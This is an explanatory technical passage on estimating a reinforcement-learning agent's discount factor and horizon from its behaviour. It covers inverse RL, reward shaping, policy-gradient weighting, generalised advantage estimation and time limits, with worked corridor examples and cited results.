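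In an environment where the actions matter in many states, two agents can be enough. Another derivation made for this explanation shows how. Let Uᵢ(s′) = r(s′) + γᵢVᵢ(s′), the total worth of entering s′ for agent i. If the actions vary enough in where they lead, the agent's policy determines Uᵢ up to a constant. It then also determines Vᵢ up to the same constant, because

Vᵢ(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(E[Uᵢ(s′)]/λ).

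Subtracting one agent's U from the other's removes the shared reward:

U₁(s) − U₂(s) = γ₁V₁(s) − γ₂V₂(s) + constant.

Only the two discount factors and the constant are still unknown. The analyst can estimate them with an ordinary linear regression of U₁ − U₂ on V₁ and V₂ across the states. If the agents have the same temperature, the analyst doesn't need to know it, because it cancels.

The regression needs at least three states, and V₂ must not be a linear function of V₁. If the agents are too alike, small errors in the policies change the results a lot, as they do when the discount factors are known. A pair with horizons of 5 and 50 steps is likely to be much more informative than a pair with horizons of 50 and 60.

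This all assumes that the agents have the same reward. If one medical team cares more than another about the risks of leaving a patient on a ventilator, that concern may appear in the estimates as a shorter horizon. With enough agents and states, the equations may have no solution if the assumption is false. With few agents, some set of discount factors can still satisfy the equations, so the error can go unnoticed.

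### Two algorithms that recover the order but not the levels

Trying every combination of discount factors becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, since three agents already require about a million combinations. Yao and colleagues therefore developed two algorithms, each with an outer and an inner part. The outer part uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide which discount factors to try next. The inner part finds a reward for those discount factors and scores the combination.

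One algorithm by Yao and colleagues is for agents that always take the best action. An earlier method by Ng and Russell finds the reward that maximizes the margin by which the agent's actions beat the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. Summing these margins over several agents can give two of them the same discount factor, and in the toy domain it returned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. Yao and colleagues instead solve a linear program to find the states and actions where a strict preference is possible. A further linear program then finds the reward that maximizes the smallest margin among them, and the score is that margin minus the penalty.

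The other algorithm is for soft-optimal agents. For each combination of discount factors, it searches for a shared reward that yields policies with the same discounted feature totals as the agents'. If it finds one to within a tolerance, it scores the combination by the agents' total discounted entropy; otherwise the score is negative. Yao and colleagues prove that maximising the discounted likelihood over the discount factors may not reproduce the agents' policies, so the algorithm uses this score instead.

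Both algorithms put the agents in the right order of patience in all three tasks. With three agents, a random guess would be right one time in six, so this is unlikely to be luck. The levels were much less accurate. These are the results for the soft-optimal agents:

| Task | True discount factors | Learned discount factors | True horizons (steps) | Learned horizons (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
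| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 1.4, 2, 20 | 2.1, 5.6, 50 |
| Big-small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 1.1, 1.8, 10 | 1.4, 2.6, 50 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 1, 1.3, 2.1 | 1, 1.4, 2.2 |

In the big-small task, agents choose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away, and in the cliff task they trade the risk of a fall against a large reward. (The paper gives the first big-small agent's discount factor as 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

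Eight of the nine estimates are too high, and none is too low. The score is a likely reason. Because the algorithm accepts approximate matches, more combinations qualify than under the exact rank test, and it selects the one with the greatest discounted entropy. For a fixed policy, that sum increases with γ because later steps count for more. The algorithm is therefore biased towards high discount factors for a reason unrelated to the agents.

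The margin-based score has a similar weakness, since an agent's own discount factor need not give the widest margins. At least four of that algorithm's nine estimates fell outside the range of discount factors for which the agent's policy is optimal under the true reward.

The learned rewards were still often good. In the cliff task, both algorithms found rewards that led to no measurable loss in new environments, and in the big-small task the average loss was about 4 per cent. A reward that works well in new environments is therefore weak evidence that the discount factors learned with it are correct.

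### Choosing a discount factor by prediction

Cross-validation is a simpler way to choose γ. The analyst hides part of the data, fits a reward to the rest at each of several discount factors, and keeps the discount factor whose policy best predicts the hidden actions. Xu and colleagues used this procedure to choose the discount factor for fitting the reward, which may differ from the agent's own.

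The experiments used four simulated tasks, two grid worlds with rewards at a few goals and two object worlds with rewards in many places. Each task had ten random environments, and the expert's γ was always 0.99. In each environment, the procedure drew 20 candidate values of γ between 0 and 0.99, fitted a reward for each using 80 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs, and tested the result on the other 20 per cent. The experiments applied this procedure to two IRL methods, Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum entropy IRL. For maximum entropy IRL, they varied the number of steps it planned ahead instead of γ.

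With limited data, the number of wrongly predicted actions fell as the fitting discount rose, then increased sharply. Cross-validation chose discounts that gave nearly as few errors as the best available, and fewer than 0.99 did. That it always chose a value below 0.99 means little by itself, because the search considered only such values.

The best fitting discount was high when data were extremely scarce, dropped sharply as more data became available, and then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. A high fitting discount lets the algorithm extend what it has learned to nearby states without data, which is most useful when the data cover very few states. But it also makes the result more sensitive to chance variation in the sample, and this effect dominates when there is a moderate amount of data.

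### The error bound and the number of possible policies

Xu and colleagues support this explanation with a bound on how much value is lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor, g the fitting discount and N the number of recorded state-action pairs. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and |Π_g| is the number of policies that the algorithm could arrive at using g. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in any of the n states is at most

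2R/(1 − g)² × √[log(n|Π_g|/δ)/(2N)] + R(γ₀ − g)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − g)].

(The theorem as printed has 2δ in place of δ, but its proof arrives at δ.)

The first term accounts for errors in the estimated reward, and it shrinks with more data and grows with g. The second accounts for the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero when g = γ₀. An intermediate value of g can therefore minimize the total.

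The bound is useful only as a qualitative guide. Suppose n = 100, N = 100, γ₀ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. Even if |Π_g| is 1, the most favourable value, the bound is at least about 99.4R, and the loss cannot exceed 100R anyway because that is the most an agent can collect. The proof also shows only that some reward consistent with the data is close to the true one, but the algorithm may return a different one.

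A more basic problem concerns |Π_g|, which Xu and colleagues define as the number of policies that are optimal at g for at least one reward that has a single best immediate action in each state. They claim that this number increases with g, from exactly one policy at g = 0 to nearly all policies as g approaches 1, and they say this growth is why a high fitting discount overfits.

The claim does not follow from this definition. As shown earlier, any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor if the reward for its action in each state is 1 higher than the reward for the other actions. Such a reward satisfies the condition, so Π₀ contains every deterministic policy. With 100 states and four actions, Π₀ has 4¹⁰⁰ policies instead of one, and the number cannot grow as g increases.

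The published proof shows only that each individual reward has a single optimal policy at g = 0. The broader claim would be correct if the analyst knew in advance which action had the highest immediate reward in every state and were uncertain only about the sizes of the rewards. But an analyst doing IRL usually doesn't know which action that is.

The corrected bound still contains the trade-off, because 1/(1 − g)² grows with g. The experimental results do not depend on the theorem. However, the explanation that a low fitting discount helps by leaving fewer policies to choose from lacks support. A low value may instead help because of how a particular algorithm chooses among the many rewards that fit, in which case another algorithm could work best with a different value.

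### Why the best predictor need not be the agent's discount factor

The expert's horizon was 100 steps throughout these experiments, but the selected fitting discount changed with the amount of data. A fitting discount can be the right choice for predicting actions in unrecorded states, but it should not be reported as an estimate of the agent's γ or horizon.

More data from the same environment would not identify the agent's discount factor. Once the analyst has the complete policy, each γ has some reward that reproduces it, so all discount factors can predict the held-out actions equally well. Xu and colleagues found that, with plenty of data, the linear program made few errors even when fitted with a very low discount factor, because it could match the expert's action in each state without planning.

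Held-out choices help identify the agent's γ only if the competing explanations make different predictions for those choices. In the earlier example, three pairs of γ and later reward made the same predictions at a delay of ten steps but not at 20. Holding out some of the ten-step choices would not distinguish the pairs, so the analyst would have to hold out choices at 20 steps.

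## How reward shaping distorts the estimate

An analyst may know a task's reward but not the reward used to train the agent. If a task gives a reward only on completion, a new agent can act for a long time without receiving anything to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. An agent that seems to pursue a distant goal may be collecting these smaller rewards one step at a time. An estimate based only on the task's reward would then make the agent look more far-sighted than it is. Other added rewards can make an agent look less far-sighted than it is.

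### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of its closeness to the goal. The designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this addition preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other change may alter the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of online notes, traces a similar invariance result to Porteus in 1975.

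The proof adds up the shaping terms over an episode of T steps:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each state between the first and last adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it, with the same weight, on departure, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent's actions cannot change Φ(s₀), and the other term vanishes in a task that never ends, provided that Φ is bounded. For tasks that do end, the usual convention is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

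This kind of shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). It therefore also preserves soft-optimal policies, and it changes only V′ in the feasible reward set that Cao and colleagues described. The shaped and unshaped rewards give the same estimate of γ unless the analyst uses the fractional tolerance for nearly optimal policies, because shaping changes the best achievable value.

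### When the shaping discount differs from the agent's

The potentials cancel only if the γ in the shaping term equals the γ with which the agent discounts. Let the shaping discount be γₛ and the agent's discount be γₐ. The potential of the state reached at step t + 1 now has weight γₐᵗγₛ on arrival and −γₐᵗ⁺¹ on departure, which leaves γₐᵗ(γₛ − γₐ). With the same conditions on the final state, the shaping terms sum to

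−Φ(s₀) + (γₛ − γₐ) Σ γₐᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁).

The agent therefore acts as if it received an extra reward of (γₛ − γₐ)Φ(s′) on reaching each state s′. For states with positive potential, this extra reward is positive if γₐ is below γₛ and negative if γₐ is above it. Adding a constant to Φ makes no difference when the discounts match, but otherwise it rewards or penalises the agent for every step the episode continues.

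Some designers create this mismatch on purpose. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) speed up training by lowering the agent's discount from γ to γ̃ and adding (γ − γ̃)h(s′) to the reward, where h is a guess at the optimal value function. They show that this is equivalent to using potential-based shaping with the original γ while the agent discounts at γ̃. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) also keeps the original γ in the shaping term and lowers the agent's discount, which it then changes gradually during training.

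### A corridor in which shaping replaces foresight

The mismatch has its largest effect when Φ is the optimal value function for γₛ. Write V* for this function and Q* for the matching action values. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

r + γₛE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Like the earlier reward of 0 for the agent's own actions and −1 for all others, this makes the long-horizon policy optimal at every γₐ, including 0. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, describe the result as shortening the planning horizon to one step.

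The following corridor is invented for illustration. It has four cells, A to D, and the agent starts in A. In any cell it can leave at once for a reward of 1, or move right. Moving right pays nothing until the agent goes through the exit beyond D, which pays 2. From A, that reward is worth 2γ³, so without shaping an agent walks to the far exit only if γ is above 0.794. A designer who sets γₛ to 0.9 and uses the optimal values as the potential creates these rewards:

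| Cell | Potential | Shaped reward for moving right | Shaped reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.458 | 0 | −0.458 |
| B | 1.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| C | 1.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −1 |

An agent with γₐ = 0 walks the whole corridor, because moving right earns more shaped reward at every step. An analyst who uses the unshaped reward would infer a γ above 0.794 and a horizon of at least 4.9 steps, although the agent considers only the next reward. With the shaped reward, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits, which is correct because walking to the exit carries no information about γₐ.

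Shaping can also make a soft-optimal agent's discount factor impossible to identify. If Φ is the soft-optimal value function for γₛ, the expected shaped reward is λ log π(a|s). As shown earlier, this reward is consistent with the agent's policy under every discount factor.

### Potentials that are only roughly right

A designer who knew the optimal value function would not need to train an agent, so real potentials are approximations. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses half the potentials in the table. Under the mismatch formula, walking from A is then worth γₐ³ + 0.729, the average of the agent's own valuation, 2γₐ³, and the designer's, 1.458. The agent walks if γₐ is above 0.647, so an agent with γₐ = 0.7 would walk and appear to have a discount factor above 0.794. At about 69 per cent of the full potentials, even an agent with γₐ = 0 walks.

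Potentials that are too large can reverse the error. If the designer doubles the potentials in the table, moving right still gives zero reward as far as D, but the last step gives 2 − 4 = −2. Leaving from A gives an immediate reward of −1.916. An agent with γₐ = 0.99 values the later loss at −1.941, so it leaves, although its horizon is 100 steps. An analyst who uses the unshaped reward would estimate that its horizon is below 4.9 steps.

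A potential can mislead the analyst even if it doesn't match the optimal values. Cheng and colleagues give an example with ten states in a row, where the best policy at γ = 0.9 always moves right. With the discount halved to 0.45 and no potential, the agent learns a short-sighted policy. With the values of a random policy as the potential, it achieves the best possible return at the same halved discount. The random policy performs badly, but its values rise and fall along the row in the same way as the optimal ones. An analyst using the original reward would see behaviour that suits a horizon of ten steps, although the agent trained with a horizon of 1.8.

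A more accurate potential can replace more foresight. Sun and colleagues show that if the potential is wrong by ε, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose return on the order of γε/(1 − γ), while one that looks k steps ahead loses at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.9, these expressions equal 9ε for one step and about 1.4ε for five. An agent with a short horizon and a good potential can therefore pass a test for near-optimal long-horizon behaviour.

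Even shaping with matched discounts can mislead an analyst if training stops early. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose action values start at Φ. Suppose the corridor's designer keeps the potentials in the table but sets both γₛ and γₐ to 0.7. Early in training, the agent may value moving right from A at 0.7 × 1.62 = 1.13 and walk. Once its values have converged, walking is worth only 0.69 and the agent leaves. The theorem of Ng and co-authors applies to the converged policy, but the analyst's trajectories may come from early training.

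### Step costs, survival bonuses and progress rewards

Many added rewards are not potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts giving an agent a reward of Φ at every step with rewarding it for increases in Φ. In the first case, the agent can collect the reward repeatedly by staying where Φ is high, and no later penalty cancels it.

The next table shows how three such additions change the corridor. The cost and the bonus apply at every step, including the last. The middle column gives the discount factor above which an optimal agent walks from A to the far exit.

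| Reward missing from the analyst's model | Agent walks if γ is above | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.794 | None |
| Cost of 0.2 per step | 0.908 | Too low |
| Bonus of 0.2 per step | 0.702 | Too high |
| Bonus of 0.4 for each move into B, C or D | 0.521 | Too high |

With the step cost, an agent with γ = 0.85 leaves at once, so an analyst who doesn't know about the cost would conclude that γ is below 0.794. With either bonus, an agent with γ = 0.75 walks to the far exit and appears to have a γ above 0.794.

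Whether a missing reward or a step penalty raises or lowers the estimate depends on the layout of the task. A missing reward raises the estimate if it favours the option whose known rewards come later, and lowers it if it favours the one whose known rewards come sooner. Step penalties usually lower the estimate because waiting takes more steps. But if an agent that left the corridor early had to walk a long way outside before the episode ended, the same penalty could favour the far exit and raise the estimate.

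A survival bonus can also produce behaviour that fits no discount factor. Suppose the agent can stand still and receive a bonus of 0.2 per step. If its γ is above 0.909, the endless bonuses are worth more than finishing, so it never leaves. Under the unshaped reward, standing still earns nothing and leaving earns 1 immediately, so standing still is suboptimal at every γ. Randløv and Alstrøm observed a failure of this kind in 1998, when an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal circled instead, repeatedly collecting its shaping reward. As Bahrpeyma explains, potential-based shaping with matched discounts removes the gain from such loops. In these cases, the analyst can at least tell that the reward is wrong, because no discount factor fits.

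Potential-based shaping can act as an ordinary bonus if the potential is not zero when an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a zero potential in all terminal states. If the corridor's designer gives the far exit a potential of 1, walking from A is worth 2γ³ + γ⁴ even when the discounts match. An agent with γ = 0.75 values this at 1.16 and walks, but it would leave if the potential were zero. The same problem can arise when a time limit ends the episode, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) reports a correction by Grześ that sets the potential to zero wherever the trajectory stops.

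### Dense rewards for language-model agents

Language-model agents often take many steps before an automatic check shows whether they have succeeded, so researchers have developed several ways to reward intermediate steps. A simple one is a progress reward, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping with γₛ = 1. An agent with a discount factor γₐ < 1 in effect receives an extra (1 − γₐ)Φ(s′) for reaching each state s′, which makes it look more patient when progress leads towards the final reward.

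*Tev* (2026) rewards changes in a progress measure that equals 1 exactly when the task's verifier passes. To reward partial progress, it deliberately gives up the guarantee that optimal policies stay unchanged, but any successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one. An analyst who knew only about the final check might infer a long horizon when the agent completes a long task, even though each advance had earned an immediate reward.

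Other methods use a language model to write the shaping code. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes a progress function that serves as a potential alongside the reward for success. This can preserve the optimal policy if the discounts match and the final potential is zero. The generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) have no such guarantee, because they omit the discount correction and may include penalties for making no progress. That paper also warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer trajectories, and that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which trajectory the agent prefers. *RSPO* (2026) describes a method, ReasonRAG, whose penalties based on the number of steps would instead tend to make an agent look impatient.

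The discount factor listed in a training configuration may not be the one the analyst needs. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses η to discount returns and γ only for differences in potential, with a default of γ = 1. Reading that value as the training discount would wrongly imply an infinite horizon. The potential is the average discounted return over all visits to the same observation within a group of attempts, so the method judges an action partly by the estimated value of the state it leads to. This resembles the corridor example, but the mismatch formula does not apply directly because PGPO rescales the differences within each group and adds them to the estimated benefit of an action instead of to its reward. It also gives the differences more weight on tasks where the agent seldom succeeds, so any distortion may vary from task to task.

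*SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, makes the shaping discount depend on length and reports lower token use. By the mismatch formula, a shaping discount below the agent's own would penalize states with positive potential. Shorter answers might then reflect that penalty rather than a short horizon.

### Estimating γ when shaping is possible

The best remedy is to obtain the reward code used to train the agent. The analyst should check the coefficient on Φ(s′), the discount applied to returns, and the potential at the end of an episode, since an error in any of these can change the optimal policy. Potentials that change during training need an extra check. Bahrpeyma explains that they still cancel if the potential used when the agent arrives in a state is also the one subtracted when it leaves. The cancellation fails if the software reuses stored experience and combines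 an old departure value with a newer arrival value.

If the code is unavailable, the analyst can repeat the estimate for each plausible reward. For the corridor with γₛ = 0.9, the results are:

| Candidate reward | If the agent walks from A | If the agent leaves from A |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | γ above 0.794 | γ below 0.794 |
| Half the potentials | γ above 0.647 | γ below 0.647 |
| Full potentials | Any γ | No γ |

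If the agent walks and all three rewards are plausible, the analyst cannot exclude any discount factor. If it leaves, the analyst can rule out shaping with the full potentials and conclude that γ is below 0.794. Reporting the estimate for each candidate reward shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of reward.

A more direct test places the agent where following the potential and pursuing the real reward lead to different actions. For example, the far exit could give a reward of 0.5 while the potentials stay the same. An agent trained in this corridor with γₐ = 0 walks as far as D and then leaves for a reward of 1, while a far-sighted agent whose discount matches the shaping discount leaves from A. As with the waiting delays, this test suits an already trained agent only if the agent could observe the exit's reward and trained on a range of values. Switching off the shaping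 reward during the test would not change the agent's behavior, because a trained agent with fixed weights does not respond to rewards.

An analyst with access to the training system can also train a second agent without shaping at the same training discount. In the original corridor, an agent with γₐ = 0 would leave from A instead of walking, which would show that the first agent's apparent patience came from the shaping reward. If both agents walk, the comparison is less informative, because it cannot distinguish γₐ = 0.8 from γₐ = 0.99.

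## Why an agent's horizon can differ from its training discount

An analyst can't infer an agent's horizon from its training discount, γ, even with the exact reward code. The algorithm uses γ to discount future rewards, but the trained agent's behaviour also depends on how heavily the updates weight each state, how episodes end, and which rewards the agent received during training.

### The missing weight on later states

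Policy-gradient methods store the policy in a list of parameters θ, usually the weights of a network, and repeatedly move θ in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, that direction is

E[Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where ψ(s, a), the gradient of log π(a|s), is the change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. The discount factor appears twice. Inside Q it discounts the rewards that follow an action, and as γᵗ it shrinks the whole update for states that the agent reaches late.

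Thomas (2014) pointed out in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* that several popular algorithms leave out γᵗ. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. None of them explicitly applies γᵗ, and only one of the eight accompanying papers draws attention to the omission.

Practitioners have a reason to leave out the γᵗ weight. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000, so the correct update gives almost no weight to most of a long episode. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with and without the weight on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor. The version without it did better on eight of them, even when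 the score was the discounted return. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) warns that restoring the weight can make performance worse, and proposes a different correction for the mismatch in how much each state counts.

Without γᵗ, the update may not be the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas prove this with an agent that makes two decisions. To receive a reward of 1, it must continue (with probability p₁) and then choose the right action (with probability p₂). The discounted return is γp₁p₂, so both parts of the correct gradient contain γ. The usual update keeps γ in the part for p₁ but loses it in the part for p₂, because the second decision comes one step later. In a true gradient, the derivative of the p₁ part with respect to p₂ must equal the derivative of the p₂ part with respect to p₁. Here the two derivatives differ by a factor of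 γ, so no function has this update as its gradient.

The agent in this example still learns to collect the reward, which is the best policy at every γ above 0. The lack of an objective therefore doesn't by itself change the effective discount factor. The theorem also covers only the plain update with exact values. Nota and Thomas note that complete algorithms such as PPO add other changes, and that each would need its own analysis.

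### When the missing weight changes behaviour

Whether omitting γᵗ matters depends on whether different states share parameters. If each state has its own parameters, γᵗ affects how fast the policy changes in a state, but Q still determines which actions become more likely. The agent then moves towards a policy that suits its training discount. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Laroche and Tachet that the usual update can reach the optimal policy in this setting, given exact values and known transitions, but caution that the result does not extend to neural networks.

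When states share parameters, improving the policy in one state can make it worse in another, and γᵗ determines the compromise between them. Thomas tested this in a task where the state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the agent's action and the state. The agent's only parameter is its average action, which is the same in every state. The middle column below is calculated from this description, and the last column gives Thomas's result.

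| Training discount | Best average action at that discount | Average action learned without γᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | about 0.5 |
| 0.995 | 0.453 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | about 0.5 |

The agent with a training discount of 0.5 had a nominal horizon of two steps, yet it learned the action that suits an undiscounted agent. Algorithms that included γᵗ found the best action in every case. The experiment directly measured a gap between training discount and behaviour, though in an agent far simpler than a modern network.

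The agent's actions have no effect on later states, so it never gives up a reward now for a larger one later, and its behavior is not evidence of patience in the ordinary sense. Fitting γ with the same one-parameter policy would give a value near 1. If the model could instead choose a separate action in each state, no γ would fit, because matching the current state is best at every discount factor.

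The discount inside Q still affects how the agent trades off immediate and delayed rewards. In another example from Nota and Thomas, an agent with γ = 0.5 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps. With the update that omits γᵗ, the agent learns to take the immediate reward, which is the correct choice for any γ below 0.707.

Thomas suggests that the usual update optimizes something closer to the average reward per step. Suppose an agent acts forever and earns an average reward of r̄. If we weight each state's discounted value by how often the agent visits that state, the total is r̄/(1 − γ), so changing γ rescales the total but doesn't change how policies rank. Thomas proves that the algorithms he studied follow the average-reward gradient under a certain condition. The condition holds, for example, if the policy does not affect which states the agent visits. But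 in that case the agent's actions have no lasting effects, so its behaviour contains no information about γ.

Shared parameters can also produce behaviour that no discount factor explains. Nota and Thomas describe an agent with γ = 0 that must use the same action probabilities in every state. Always choosing one action pays 1, then −2, then 100, while always choosing the other pays −1, then 2, then −100. If updates were weighted by γᵗ, only the first state would count, and the agent would learn the first action. Without that weighting, the gap of 4 in the second state outweighs the gap of 2 in the first, and the agent learns the second action, which loses 99 in total. That choice is the worst possible at every γ, since 1 − 2γ + 100γ² is always positive, so an analyst who tests it against the true reward will find no discount factor that fits.

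When the γᵗ weight is missing, rewards that come too late to matter at the training discount can still affect what the agent does early on. Zhang and colleagues showed this by reversing the sign of the reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05. At γ = 0.95, this happens at step 59 of an episode that can last 1,000 steps. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ordinary PPO had a much lower discounted return than a version that included the γᵗ weight. The reversed rewards had influenced its policy, although they hardly affected the discounted return directly. An analyst who can retrain the agent can therefore test for this effect by changing only the late rewards.

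### Generalised advantage estimation

Many policy-gradient agents learn from an estimate of each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average in that state. A popular estimator comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It uses a critic, a network trained to estimate the value function, and starts from the critic's one-step errors:

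δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

Here V̂ is the critic's estimate. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of these errors,

δₜ + (γλ_GAE)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ_GAE)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The designer chooses λ_GAE, which is unrelated to the temperature λ, between 0 and 1. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ_GAE = 0.95, the weights shrink by a factor of 0.9405 per step and add up to about 17 steps, compared with 100 steps for γ alone.

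The agent's horizon is 17 steps only if the critic has learned nothing. If V̂ is zero everywhere, each δ is just a reward, and the estimate is an ordinary return with a discount factor of 0.9405. If the critic is exact, the later errors average zero because V̂ already accounts for the later rewards. Only the average of δₜ then depends on the action, and its V̂(sₜ₊₁) term includes all later rewards, discounted at 0.99. In that case λ_GAE affects how noisy training is but not which policy is best.

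A short derivation made for this explanation covers the cases in between. Let e(s) be the critic's error, V̂(s) − V(s). The expected estimate equals the true advantage plus

−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ_GAE) Σ (γλ_GAE)ᵏ⁻¹ E[e(sₜ₊ₖ)],

where k runs from 1 upwards. The term −e(sₜ) is the same for every action, so it can't change the agent's preferences. The sum can, but only if different actions lead to states where the critic is wrong by different amounts. At λ_GAE = 1 the sum disappears.

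Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 20 steps. Waiting is worth 1.64. But if the critic outputs zero everywhere, the estimated value of waiting is 2 × 0.9405²⁰, or 0.59, and training pushes the agent towards the immediate reward. The critic will correct this error if the agent keeps waiting often enough for the critic to learn. If the agent stops waiting before then, the error can last, and the agent looks short-sighted.

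A critic that underestimates distant rewards makes the agent's horizon look too short, but other critic errors can lengthen it. To check whether generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is affecting the horizon, an analyst can train agents with the same γ but different values of λ_GAE. If the longest delay the agents accept changes with λ_GAE, their critics were not accurate enough to remove its influence. Zhang and colleagues left GAE out of their experiments because its effect is so similar to that of γ.

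### Time limits and the risk of termination

Most training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. If the task would have continued past that point, the target for the last value should be r + γV̂(s′), where the critic's estimate V̂(s′) stands in for the rest of the return. Software that treats the time limit as a true ending uses r alone. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the correction partial-episode bootstrapping. It also argues that when the time limit is part of the task, the agent must be able to observe the time, since otherwise it can't assign credit correctly.

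The discount factor is multiplied by the probability that the episode continues, so even a small risk of termination greatly shortens a far-sighted agent's apparent horizon. With γ = 0.999 and a 1 per cent chance that the episode ends at each step, the combined factor is about 0.989, and the apparent horizon falls from 1,000 steps to 91.

A fixed time limit that the agent cannot see has a similar effect, though not an exponential one. Suppose every training episode ends after 100 steps, the software treats the cutoff as a true ending, and the agent is equally likely to meet a given choice at any time. A reward k steps away then arrives before the cutoff with probability 1 − k/100. An agent with γ = 0.999 would value a reward of 2 after 50 steps at 1.90 if episodes continued. Because half of its attempts end before the reward arrives, it learns a value of 0.95 and takes an immediate reward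 of 1 instead. An analyst who ignores the limit would conclude that γ is below 0.986 and the horizon below 73 steps.

A time limit on training episodes doesn't cap the agent's horizon if the software uses partial-episode bootstrapping. The critic's value estimates can then include rewards beyond the cutoff, so an agent trained in 100-step segments may learn to work for rewards 500 steps away.

Someone who reads the training code can also miss discounting that comes from random episode endings. Thomas mentions cutting trajectories off at random as a way to train for a discounted return with an undiscounted algorithm. The configuration file would then list a discount factor of 1, even though a 1 per cent chance of a cutoff at each step would give the agent a horizon of 100 steps.

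The code that handles the final step of an episode usually shows which case applies. If the code is missing, the agent's behaviour can help distinguish the cases. An agent that observes a real deadline will stop pursuing distant rewards as the deadline approaches. This shift won't appear if the agent can't observe the deadline, but retraining it with a longer limit should lengthen its apparent horizon.

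### Training discounts chosen to make learning easier

Designers may choose a low training discount even when they want far-sighted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tried PPO with five discount factors from 0.95 to 1 on robot tasks limited to 1,000 steps, and the one that gave the highest total undiscounted reward was always below 1. Lower discount factors reduce random variation in the returns the critic learns from, and the experiments suggest that they also make the value function easier for a network to represent.

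The horizon a designer cares about can differ greatly from the one set by the training discount. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards on a grid within 5,000 steps. Agents with horizons of 16 and 32 steps collected the most. Short horizons did well because the next reward was usually close, and collecting nearby rewards one after another is a good way to collect them all. When the agent had to reach a single distant goal while avoiding lava, the best horizons ranged from 32 to 512 steps.

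An estimate of 16 steps would therefore correctly describe the foraging agent's behaviour and agree with the training code, but it would not describe what the designer wanted. Inferring a long horizon from the agent's high total score would also be a mistake, since the agents with longer horizons scored lower.

A low discount can also be present in the training without appearing in the configuration. Amit and colleagues prove that, for several learning methods based on one-step errors, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Simple algebra shows why such an equivalence is possible. For a lower discount g,

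r + gV(s′) = r + γV(s′) − (γ − g)V(s′).

The last term lowers the target in proportion to the value of the next state. Training with a listed γ of 0.99 while shrinking every next-state value by one eleventh is equivalent to training with γ = 0.9, which gives the agent a horizon of 10 steps instead of 100. Other penalties may not be exactly equivalent to a change in discount, but any term that shrinks the critic's estimates of the future is worth checking. One sign of hidden discounting is that the critic's values are consistently lower than the agent's actual returns, discounted at the listed γ.

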